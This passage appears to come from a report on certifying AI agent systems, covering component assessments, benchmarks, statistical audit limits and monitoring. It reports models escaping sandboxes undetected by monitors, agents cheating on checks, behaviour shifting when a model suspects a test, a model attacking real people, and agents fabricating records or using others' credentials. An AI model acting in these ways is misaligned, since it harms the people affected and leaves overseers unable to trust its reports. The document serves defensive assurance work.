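| Sandbox | Which files and hosts a confined program can reach | The operating system works, and the settings match the tested ones | Whether the firm has opened other routes |
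| Log writer | That it keeps every entry it receives, even under load, and reveals tampering | The harness or gateway reports each action truthfully | Whether the log matches a second record |
| Tool server | What each function does with given arguments | The version and access rights stay the same | Which account it uses here, and what outsiders can put in its results |
| Human approval | That the screen shows the recipient and attachment, and that approval covers only that action | Reviewers have enough time and knowledge | How many requests reviewers face, and how many bad ones they refuse |
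| Whole agent | Success and violation rates in a simulated firm | The simulation resembles the real firm | Real users, data and other agents |

The policy engine, sandbox and log writer are the best candidates for separate certificates, because the assumptions behind them are mostly facts that a firm can check, such as whether the gateway alone holds the mail password. A model's test results depend on the assumption that the tests resemble the firm's work, which no inspection can confirm in the same way. A certificate for a prompt alone would be almost useless, since the wording matters only through its effect on a particular model.

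For a tool server, the supplier's identity matters as well as the code. According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), a 2026 audit found that 12 per cent of the skills in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, were malicious.

Under the open Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its skills, and other agents use the card to decide which tasks to give it. The card is a claim about the whole agent, whose limits depend on its model, prompt, tools and guardrails together. Red Hat therefore built a tool, AgentTrust, that compares the card with the agent's behaviour.

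If an agent's card offers current weather, AgentTrust sends it requests it should answer, such as the weather in Paris, requests it should refuse, such as scheduling a meeting, and near misses, such as how much snow Boston had last winter. A language model grades each reply, and the software checks the trace to see which tools the agent called. An agent that politely refuses to schedule the meeting after calling a tool its card doesn't mention would score well on the reply alone, but a single call of this kind reduces its whole score to zero.

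Red Hat found that violations cluster around the near misses, but it reports no error rates for the method. AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, and a language model that judges another may share its blind spots. The checks on tools also require the agent's traces, which the buyer of a hosted agent may not have access to. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose name the model, prompts, tools and environment together, so they don't certify the agent alone.

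### The FIOR assessment

AI Gateway, a product that sits between a firm's agents and the systems they use, recently went through an independent assessment in Britain, so it is a good test of how much a buyer learns from examining one part of an agent system. Its maker, FIOR, a British company founded in 2025, announced on 16 November 2026 that the security firm NCC Group had evaluated 72 security claims about the product. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes the product and the findings.

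Each agent behind the gateway receives a digital identity tied to the hardware it runs on, with built-in constraints on scope, rate, time and network. When the agent attempts an action, the gateway checks the request against the firm's policy and its lists of approved models and tools, and blocks anything outside them. It also keeps a signed, chained record of every action. These functions match much of what the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended for agents in August.

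NCC Group used Principles Based Assurance, an NCSC method. Assessors break each broad principle into smaller claims, examine the vendor's evidence, and grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. The NCSC approves the laboratories but doesn't carry out the assessments. NCC Group (2025) says it was one of three laboratories accredited when the scheme began. The NCSC says the method never gives just a pass or fail, so a buyer has to read the findings.

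In FIOR's case, NCC Group found no unmet claims and none that rested on an assumption. It recorded one doubt, about whether people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the gateway, and recommended that FIOR complete its accessibility testing.

The claims are mostly about the gateway as a piece of software. NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) lists 70. (FIOR's assessment had 72, perhaps because the NCSC reviews the list every year.) Of the 70, 45 cover how the vendor designs, builds, distributes and supports its product, for example whether it verifies third-party components and tells customers about incidents. The other 25 cover the product in use, including its passwords, encryption and security logs.

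According to the same document, the scheme does not assess how well a product performs its intended function, even when that function is security. NCC Group's findings are therefore evidence that an outsider would struggle to break into AI Gateway, but not that the product blocks the actions it should. Biometric Update also notes that the assessment is not a certification, although a product that completes it may carry the label "NCSC CRTF – Cyber Resilience Assessed".

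The scheme's approach makes sense because one set of claims can cover a router, a camera or an agent gateway, and a gateway that attackers could take over would be useless whatever its rules. But a firm considering the product for its document agent would still have to decide which emails to forbid, test whether the gateway blocks them, and check that the agent has no way around it. The assessment contains no evidence about the agents behind the gateway, so it can't show whether the agent's summaries are accurate or whether it obeys planted instructions.

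The scheme also covers only a limited threat. NCSC's *Assuring technology* describes it as testing resilience to a "commodity threat" through public or less trusted connections, meaning roughly the attacks that ordinary criminals can mount. A capable hijacked agent probing the gateway from inside the firm may well be a harder test.

Besides assigning grades, the assessors documented outgoing connections from the gateway to a control service that FIOR hosts, although FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's premises. The report doesn't specify what those connections carry, so a law firm should ask.

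The findings apply only to version 26.2, and later versions need a new assessment. The NCSC reduces this work by letting a vendor reuse evidence from an earlier assessment for the 45 claims about its engineering and support, if the vendor states that the evidence still applies.

### Why a gate may need to know the history

Suppose the firm wants to certify what the gate does as well as how well it resists attack. Zhong and Zhu (2026) prove in *AI Harness* that a safe gate can be impossible to certify if the certifier simplifies the analysis by considering only the system's present state and allowing for every proposal the model could make in that state, whatever happened earlier.

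For example, suppose an agent that files court papers has a finished paper due in one minute and proposes to file it. Under the rule, the paper must reach the right court on time and must not go to any other court. In some runs, the agent has already read a notice moving the case from court A to court B.

| Earlier in the run | Send to court A | Send to court B | Hold the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
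| No transfer notice | Complies | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Transfer notice | Breaks the rule | Complies | Breaks the rule |

A gate that stores whether a notice has arrived can comply in both rows. In an analysis based only on the present state, the two rows are the same situation, so the gate must give the same response to both. No single response complies in both rows, so the certifier has to refuse the certificate, even though the analysis covered the only proposal the agent makes.

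Zhong and Zhu turn this into an exact test. For a state x and a proposal a, let H(x, a) be the set of histories after which the model might make that proposal. Let S(x, h, a) be the responses that are safe after history h. Dropping the history costs nothing if, for every state that the full analysis would certify and every proposal possible there, some response is safe after all of the histories:

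⋂ S(x, h, a) ≠ ∅, taken over every h in H(x, a)

When this fails, the loss can be total. Zhong and Zhu give an example with two states, two histories and two proposals, in which the gate can only pass the proposal on. In terms of the document agent, suppose that either client 1's folder or client 2's is open, and that the agent only ever proposes to email the lawyer of the client it is working for. If the open folder matches the client at the start and never changes, nothing leaks. But in an analysis that includes the open folder and omits the client, the agent might email either lawyer, and one of those emails would be a leak, so the analysis certifies nothing.

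The simplified analysis errs only on the side of caution, since it never certifies a state that the full analysis would reject. For many gates, the error may not matter. The mail gateway, for example, can always refuse an email without breaking any rule about leaks, whatever has happened before. The error becomes a problem when doing nothing is also a violation, as with the court deadline, or when the certificate guarantees that the work will get done.

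Zhong and Zhu's experiments illustrate this second case. A model made a series of updates through back-end systems, and the system in charge could change. They ran 450 episodes under each of four set-ups. The table covers the 428 episodes in each set-up in which the model's proposals stayed within the range the analysis allowed.

| Set-up | Violations | Episodes completed | Completions that the gate could verify |
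|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| No information about which system is in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited authority to route updates | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| No check that an update took effect | 0 | 410 | None certifiable |

None of the set-ups led to a violation. Without information about which system was in charge, waiting was the only response that was safe in every case, so the gate waited and the agent finished nothing. A vendor could truthfully advertise the second set-up as having no violations in 428 episodes.

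In the other 22 episodes of each set-up, about 5 per cent, the model proposed something the analysis had not allowed for, so the guarantees don't apply to those episodes. A certifier should ask how often this happens with the firm's own model.

The gate can sometimes use the proposal to make up for missing history. If the agent names court B only after reading a transfer notice, the gate can infer from a proposal naming court B that a notice arrived. But this makes the certificate depend on the model's behaviour again, and a planted instruction that made the agent name court B would mislead the gate. It is safer for the gate to record the notice's arrival itself.

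A gate's certificate should therefore list the facts about earlier steps that the gate needs, and the firm has to show that those facts reach it. The harness can drop some of them, because many harnesses use a language model to summarise long conversations. Zhong and Zhu point out that such a summary is adequate only if it keeps every distinction that affects later proposals and safe responses. If the gate relies on a summary that left out the transfer notice, it can analyse only the present state. Keeping everything isn't always practical, because the exact record of what might be true can grow exponentially in the worst case.

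### HarnessAudit

Zhong and Zhu study one gate and one model. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure what happens when many real parts run together. Their benchmark, HarnessAudit-Bench, has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare, legal compliance and software engineering. The requests are all harmless, so the risk lies in what the agents do to fulfil them.

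Most of the tasks run on simulated services. In the main tests, an average of 4.6 agents share each task, and each agent has a role with its own permissions. The average task has 8.5 useful tool permissions, 27.9 forbidden tools and 18.7 unnecessary ones. The designers also planted decoys, such as files that look relevant but lie outside the task. The marking rules stay hidden until the run ends. The software records every tool call, data access and message between agents, so the marking doesn't rely on the agents' own accounts. For half of the tasks, Liu and colleagues added disturbances such as planted instructions, vague requests and tool errors.

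The comparison covers ten configurations. Seven ran a model in OpenClaw, and three used the model developer's own harness, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The safety score in the table is the average score for following the rules on tools, data and information sharing, weighted by severity. The overall score multiplies the safety score by a mixture of task completion, correct actions and stability under disturbance. The best possible value for every score is 1.

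| Model | Harness | Safety | Task completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

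The other three models, GLM 5V Turbo, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored between 0.29 and 0.31 overall in OpenClaw.

Changing the harness changed the same model's safety score by up to 0.19, and not always in the same direction. Both Claude models broke fewer rules in their developer's harness than in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 broke more rules in Codex than in OpenClaw because it took many more actions in Codex. A buyer would therefore have learned little about either product from a safety score for GPT-5.4 alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first overall despite one of the lowest completion scores, and configurations with higher completion scores tended to break more rules.

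Access to data was the weakest of the three safety measures in all ten configurations. The agents usually chose a reasonable tool but then used it on the wrong file or record. A certificate for the tool server would miss this, since the server carried out the calls it received.

Teams of agents did worse than single agents. On a scale where 1 means no violations, single agents scored 0.91 for tool use and 0.85 for data access, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63. Teams can also break communication rules that don't apply to a single agent. They scored 0.84 for contacting only permitted colleagues but 0.58 for what they told them, so the more common failure was passing sensitive information to a permitted colleague, even though each agent might have passed a test on its own.

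These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may obey more of the rules, but the differences between harnesses are more likely to persist. GPT-5.4 also did some of the grading, including the scores for stability under disturbance, but simple matching against the written rules identified the boundary violations. This is encouraging for runtime constraints, because a gate using the same rules could have blocked the forbidden file accesses that the matching detected. The benchmark's designers had already written the rules for each role, however, and the firm would have to write its own.

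### Whether certificates for parts add up

The main argument for certifying parts is that there are far fewer parts than combinations of them. If the market had five models, four harnesses and ten tool servers, there would be 200 ways to pick one of each but only 19 products to certify. Real agents use several tools at once, so the number of combinations is far larger. Testers would also have to retest every combination containing a part whenever that part was updated. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) cites support for modular, supplier-driven development as a reason the car industry values the approach. A supplier can also test one gateway much more thoroughly than any of its customers could.

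However, much of the harm agents do comes from interactions between components, as when two individually permitted steps together leak a file. HarnessAudit's results suggest that such failures are common.

Separate certificates also help only if somebody checks the assumptions behind them. ZVEI warns car makers, who employ safety engineers, that the buyer's share of this work is easy to overlook. A small law firm buying a document agent probably has no safety engineers. It also can't combine suppliers' test results by multiplying their failure rates, because agents built on the same model may fail together.

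The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are strongest for different parts. The mail gateway's guarantee holds whatever the model does, so its certificate remains useful in any firm that routes all its mail through the gateway. A model's results, however, depend on everything around it. It therefore makes sense to certify gates, sandboxes and log writers separately, and to test the assembled agent for whatever they don't enforce. A certificate for a part should also state its assumptions in a form the buyer can check, such as "no other program holds the mail password" rather than "the customer configures the agent appropriately".

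### Reassessment after a change

If the assumptions are explicit, the firm can use them to identify which certificates a change affects. The table covers the five most common changes to an agent system.

| Change | What to assess again | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The whole agent, any gate that uses the model as a judge, and whether the log still captures every action | Exact rules, the sandbox |
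| New prompt | The whole agent, and how often it asks for approval | The gate, sandbox and log writer |
| New tool | The tool server, the policy's coverage, the sandbox's routes, the log's fields and the whole agent | Tests of the model alone |
| New data source | Sensitivity labels, resistance to planted instructions, and what approvers see | The policy engine's code, the log writer |
| New permission | The policy, the largest possible loss, and the sequences of steps that the permission allows | Tests of the model alone, the sandbox if its settings stay the same |

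A new model can affect parts that seem unrelated to it. The research tool SWE-agent loses log entries when a model requests several tools at once, so its log might be complete with one model and incomplete with its successor, even if the logging code stays the same. A tool server run by another company can also change without the firm's knowledge, so the firm should compare the server's tool descriptions with the certified ones at the start of each run.

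Adding a data source is probably the easiest change to overlook, because nobody edits any software. If the firm lets its document agent read incoming email as well as the matter folder, strangers can now put text in front of the model. The policy engine still applies its rules correctly, but the tests of the whole agent no longer cover its working conditions.

Common Criteria schemes have long experience of deciding how much of an evaluation to repeat when a product changes. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) requires the vendor to write an impact analysis. If the change is minor, the scheme extends the existing certificate to the new version, a process called maintenance. If it is major, evaluators must examine the product again. Correcting a spelling in the gateway's manual would be minor, while changing how the gateway matches recipients to the approved list would be major.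 A change of model is hard to call minor, since no one can list in advance what it affects.

Several minor changes can add up to a major one. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's Common Criteria scheme, tells vendors to compare each new version with both the previous version and the one first certified. Agent standards need the same rule. AIUC-1, for example, requires formal approval for a change that moves evaluation scores by about ten per cent. A vendor that compared each version only with its predecessor could make five prompt edits, each lowering the scores by four per cent, without reaching that threshold.

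An unchanged product can also become less secure as attackers find new methods. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* explains that maintenance covers only the effects of the vendor's changes and that assurance against newly discovered attacks requires a full re-evaluation. Agents need re-evaluation even more than smart cards do, because anyone who can send the firm a document can try a new attack. If the agent and its settings had not changed since January, the firm would still want new tests with planted instructions by the summer.

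## What a sample of runs shows about later runs

A certifier who retests the document agent has to draw conclusions about later runs from a limited sample. If no run in the sample broke a rule, a short calculation gives the highest violation rate consistent with that result.

### How much a clean audit rules out

Suppose the agent breaks a policy in a share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n runs in an audit are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the rate at which an entirely clean audit would happen only one time in twenty:

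(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 3,000 runs contains no violations, the 95 per cent upper limit on the violation rate is 0.1 per cent. An agent at that limit would commit about 1,000 violations in a million runs.

| Clean runs in the audit | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations in a million later runs at that limit |
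|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true violation rate may be far below the 0.1 per cent limit, or zero. The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.1 per cent, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find no violations. It is not the probability that this agent's rate is below the limit. A single violation in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 runs. Some statisticians quote the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is about 3.7/n for a sample with no violations, so a certificate should state which version it uses.

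Whether a low rate of rule-breaking is acceptable depends on how often the agent has an opportunity to break the rule. The security start-up Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat, meaning that they pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. At that rate, an agent with a hundred independent opportunities to cheat would have about a 55 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

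### What the limit assumes

Real runs are rarely as independent as the formula requires. The 3,000 runs might come from 100 client folders, with 30 runs on each. If the agent's compliance depends mostly on what is in the folder, the auditor learns little more from 30 runs on one folder than from a single run. The effective sample size is then closer to 100 than 3,000, and the limit is nearer 3 per cent.

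The later runs also have to resemble the audited ones, which is hard to ensure when attackers choose some of the agent's input. If one run in 10,000 involves a document with a planted instruction, a random sample of 3,000 runs has only about a 26 per cent chance of including one. Testers can plant the instructions themselves, as AIUC-1's quarterly retests do, but such tests measure the failure rate only against those attacks. Combining that rate with the failure rate in ordinary use requires knowing how often attacks arrive.

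The limit also depends on how many violations the auditor notices. If an audit notices only half of them, the limit is 6/n, and an auditor cannot notice an email that never reached the execution log. Monitoring software also misses violations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. If an auditor's monitor missed 45 per cent of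 violations, 3,000 runs with no detected violations would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.18 per cent.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states in its abstract that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Auditors should therefore measure what their monitor misses with each new model, for example by planting known violations, instead of reusing an old figure.

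### Choosing which runs to examine

Auditors need to sample when a person has to read the material, for instance to judge whether a summary is accurate. If software can check a rule, such as the rule that an approved grant must cover each email, the auditor can check every email in March. The claim about March then has no sampling error, and the 3/n limit matters only for predicting April.

The auditor should draw the sample from a list that the harness doesn't write, such as the gateway's record of deliveries, because nobody can select a run that is missing from the list. A firm would need about 3,000 sampled emails, all approved, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a person approved at least 99.9 per cent of its emails.

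A plain random sample of runs can also waste most of the effort. If only 1 per cent of runs send an email outside the firm, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 that do. If none of those 30 contains a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate among runs that send external email is still about 10 per cent. Sampling 3,000 runs that all send external email would lower that limit to 0.1 per cent if they too were clean, but it would provide no information about other runs.

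Auditors may prefer to search for suspicious runs, such as those with unusual recipients. This finds violations faster, but the formula doesn't apply to hand-picked runs, so a clean result shows only that the search found no violations.

### When a second agent checks the first

Many firms have one agent review another's work. If each agent misses 10 per cent of bad emails, the share that gets past both is 1 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent) only if the two agents' mistakes are independent.

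Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption on 18,000 simulated retail and finance jobs. They registered their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance. In each job, one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its requirements. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in 6,000 jobs, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor in the remaining 6,000.

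| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Same vendor, smaller model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

With the same model in both roles, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of them. Some of this overlap could come from bad handovers, which make the second agent's job harder. But when three agents worked without seeing each other's output, two agents with the same model still overlapped on 83 per cent.

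The last column misleadingly favours the same-vendor model over the different-vendor one as a partner. The same-vendor model is smaller and failed alone on many missions, which lowers its share without making its failures any less related to its partner's. On a measure that allows for the agents' different failure rates, using a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures, but changing the vendor as well made no clear difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that changing the vendor would matter, and they report that the prediction failed. They also disclose that they chose to emphasise this measure after seeing the data, though the measure they had registered gives the same result for shared models.

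The overlap can be applied to the two agents that each miss 10 per cent of bad emails. Let x be the share that both miss. The share that at least one misses is then 0.2 − x, and a 90 per cent overlap means

x = 0.9 × (0.2 − x), so x = 0.18 / 1.9 ≈ 9.5%

Multiplying the two agents' miss rates suggests that 100 of 10,000 bad emails get past both. With this overlap in what they miss, about 950 do, because the second agent catches only about 5 per cent of what the first one missed.

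The 10 per cent miss rate in the example is invented, and the overlap may be smaller for agents that seldom fail. In a side experiment, a much stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, failed on under 2 per cent of missions, and the overlap fell to 29 per cent. Using that overlap in the example gives a joint miss rate of 4.5 per cent, still more than four times the rate expected if failures were independent. Independent failures would have produced about two joint failures in the side experiment's 1,901 missions, but there were 33. The experiments covered only two kinds of work, mostly with small models, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

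When every agent has to succeed, shared failures do no harm and can even help. When the same model filled both roles, both agents succeeded on 60 per cent of missions, compared with the 38 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Multiplying success rates therefore underestimates how often a chain of similar agents succeeds. The same method applied to miss rates makes a reviewer look much better than it is.

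### Certifying a whole from measurements of its parts

A certifier who drops the independence assumption can still calculate the worst case from separate success rates. If m components succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all of them succeed is at least

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

For four components that each succeed on 75 per cent of missions, this floor is 4 × 0.75 − 3 = 0. Each component fails on a quarter of the missions, and if those quarters don't overlap, at least one component fails on every mission. With four components at 95 per cent, the floor is 80 per cent, close to the 81.5 per cent expected if the components failed independently. The floor is useful for very reliable components but often too low to be useful for today's agents.

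Measuring how often pairs of components succeed together can raise the guaranteed minimum rate at which all of them succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each succeed on 60 per cent of missions. Those rates alone give a minimum of zero. Suppose each pair succeeds together on 46.5 per cent of all missions. Within the 60 per cent where the first component succeeds, the second then succeeds on 46.5 points, and so does the third. These two portions must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 points, so all three components succeed together on at least 33 per cent of missions.

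The same reasoning works for real data if software finds the lowest joint success rate consistent with the measurements, allowing for sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for four agents that ran the same model on 717 missions. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, they could certify that all four succeed on at least 24.55 per cent of missions. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this minimum to 41.16 per cent. The single-agent rates alone would probably have given a minimum of zero, since agents running this model succeeded only about 61 per cent of the time in a similar set-up.

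All four agents succeeded on 53.3 per cent of the missions, which directly gives a lower limit of about 50 per cent. A firm that can run its whole system on enough realistic tasks should do that, and use the calculation from parts only when just smaller groups have run together.

The seemingly easier approach of assuming a standard statistical model of how failures cluster can give badly wrong estimates without any warning to the certifier. In simulations by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the assumed model matched every single and paired success rate but put the chance of complete success at 39.2 per cent when it was actually 33.0. Lower limits based on the model were meant to be correct 95 per cent of the time, but they were correct 36 per cent of the time with 250 missions and 1 per cent with 2,000, because more data narrowed the range around the wrong value.

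### Certificates that stay valid under constant monitoring

The 3/n limit also assumes that the auditor fixes the number of runs beforehand. Firms tend to watch a dashboard and announce a result when it looks good. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. If the firm restarts the count after every violation, the agent will eventually complete 3,000 clean runs in a row.

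Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt a method that lets the firm check the results after every run. It works like a series of bets that the agent is better than a stated standard, such as 99.9 per cent compliance. The score starts at 1. With one choice of bet size, each clean run multiplies it by about 1.0005 and each violation halves it. The firm may issue the certificate once the score reaches 20.

If the agent's rate of clean runs never exceeds 99.9 per cent, each bet is at best fair, so the score isn't expected to grow. By a mathematical result about fair bets, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, however often anybody checks it. With these stakes, an agent with no violations needs about 6,000 runs to reach 20, and a violation adds roughly 1,400. With the boldest stakes, it needs only about 3,000 clean runs, the same number as in the fixed audit, but a single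 violation removes almost the whole score.

This method allows runs to depend on one another, provided that an agent that doesn't meet the standard never has a chance of success above the standard on its next run, whatever happened in earlier runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software on 8,000 simulated agents that were exactly at an 80 per cent standard. It wrongly certified at most 4.7 per cent of them at any of the six stakes they tried.

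However, the certificate does not lapse when the agent gets worse. In one test, the software certified an agent after 14 successes and left the certificate in place through the 340 consecutive failures that followed. This is mathematically correct, because the certificate is evidence only that the agent beat the standard at some point, but a buyer would reasonably take it to describe the agent now. A certifier could add an expiry date, or run a second score that rises with failures and withdraw the certificate when that score climbs. The certificate also applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced the data, so a new model needs a new score.

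### How blocking changes the evidence

Before installing a gate, a firm can replay last year's log through it and count the violations it would have stopped. This count may misstate the gate's effect because the log contains only what the agent did when nothing stopped it. After a real refusal, the agent may give up, reword the email, or look for another route.

Ray proves that logs from runs without a gate can't show how an agent will behave once a gate blocks one of its actions. The proof uses two systems that behave identically until something blocks them. After the first block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Without a gate, their logs are the same and a judge gives their actions the same scores, so no analysis of that evidence can tell a firm which system it has.

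Ray also ran 389 tasks containing attacks twice, once with a gate and once without. With a gate based on a very small model, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a gate based on a larger model that blocked far less, the numbers were 29 and 22, a difference too small to show that the gate helped. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate. A replay would have shown none of these attacks, because it can only remove violations from the record.

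The Tether experiments also replayed recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent that Tether wrongly stops would find a harmless way to complete its task. Tether's proofs hold however an agent reacts to a refusal.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that safeguards that block actions limit what the company can learn about how its models would act without them. A clean record with a gate in place is therefore evidence about the agent and the gate together, so the firm can't rely on it after loosening the gate's rules. Ray recommends that vendors state whether the agent can tell when it has been blocked, and that they rerun the same tasks with and without the gate.

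### Whether the agent behaves the same when it suspects a test

If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, even a very large number of test runs may be misleading about later runs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from the institute's recent pre-release testing of models. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, 凤凰网 reports.

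A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic's own audits, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, measure this more closely. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a certifier doesn't know whether to adjust the result up or down.

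OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, the company's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Depending on the model, its reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

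The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. A model succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. A document agent that has learned to expect planted instructions could make the same mistake with a note in the folder that says "do not send this outside the firm".

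Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample. OpenAI also says that the models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help a buyer choose between models even if its violation rate differs from the rate in real use. But the 3/n limit is a claim about the rate itself, and 3,000 clean test runs limit only the rate in tests.

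The problem is likely to grow. OpenAI found that "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised, increased during training meant to make models more capable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may also recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

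A model can also do harm when it wrongly believes that a situation is a test. During an AISI cyber security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a document agent emails a case paper to an invented stranger, a certifier should count it as a violation, since the agent could mistake a real stranger for an invented one.

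### What deployment logs add and what they cannot replace

Logs from real use avoid much of this difficulty, because the folders, customers and consequences are real. They also reveal failures that testers did not think of. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. A certifier could require a similar staged release for the document agent, starting with a few employees and a person checking every email.

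Real records can also improve tests of a model that has not yet been released. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" takes past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method predicted how often models would misbehave after release. Its predictions were much better than those of the usual methods for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by half or more, and the models suspected a test about as rarely as they do in real use. For agents, another language model has to invent the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation.

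OpenAI still regards conventional tests as better for risks that are rare but severe, because the simulation represents only behaviour that is common enough to appear in current traffic. For example, testers have to plant instructions on purpose to find out whether an agent obeys them before a real leak happens. OpenAI also gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures, and they change the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

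Deployment logs take time to collect as well. A firm that runs its document agent 100 times a day needs a month to reach 3,000 runs, and one that runs it ten times a day needs ten months. If the vendor replaces the model before then, the count has to start again. The vendor could reach 3,000 runs sooner by combining many customers' logs, but the combined rate would describe an average customer, and a firm with unusual documents or more determined attackers could do much worse.

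## Who audits, who pays and what the auditor may see

A sample of 3,000 clean runs puts an upper bound on an agent's violation rate only if the auditor chose the runs fairly and would have reported a violation. An auditor who depends on the vendor's fees has some reason to look less hard. If the auditor sees only what the vendor provides, they may never see a run that contains a violation.

### One company in four roles

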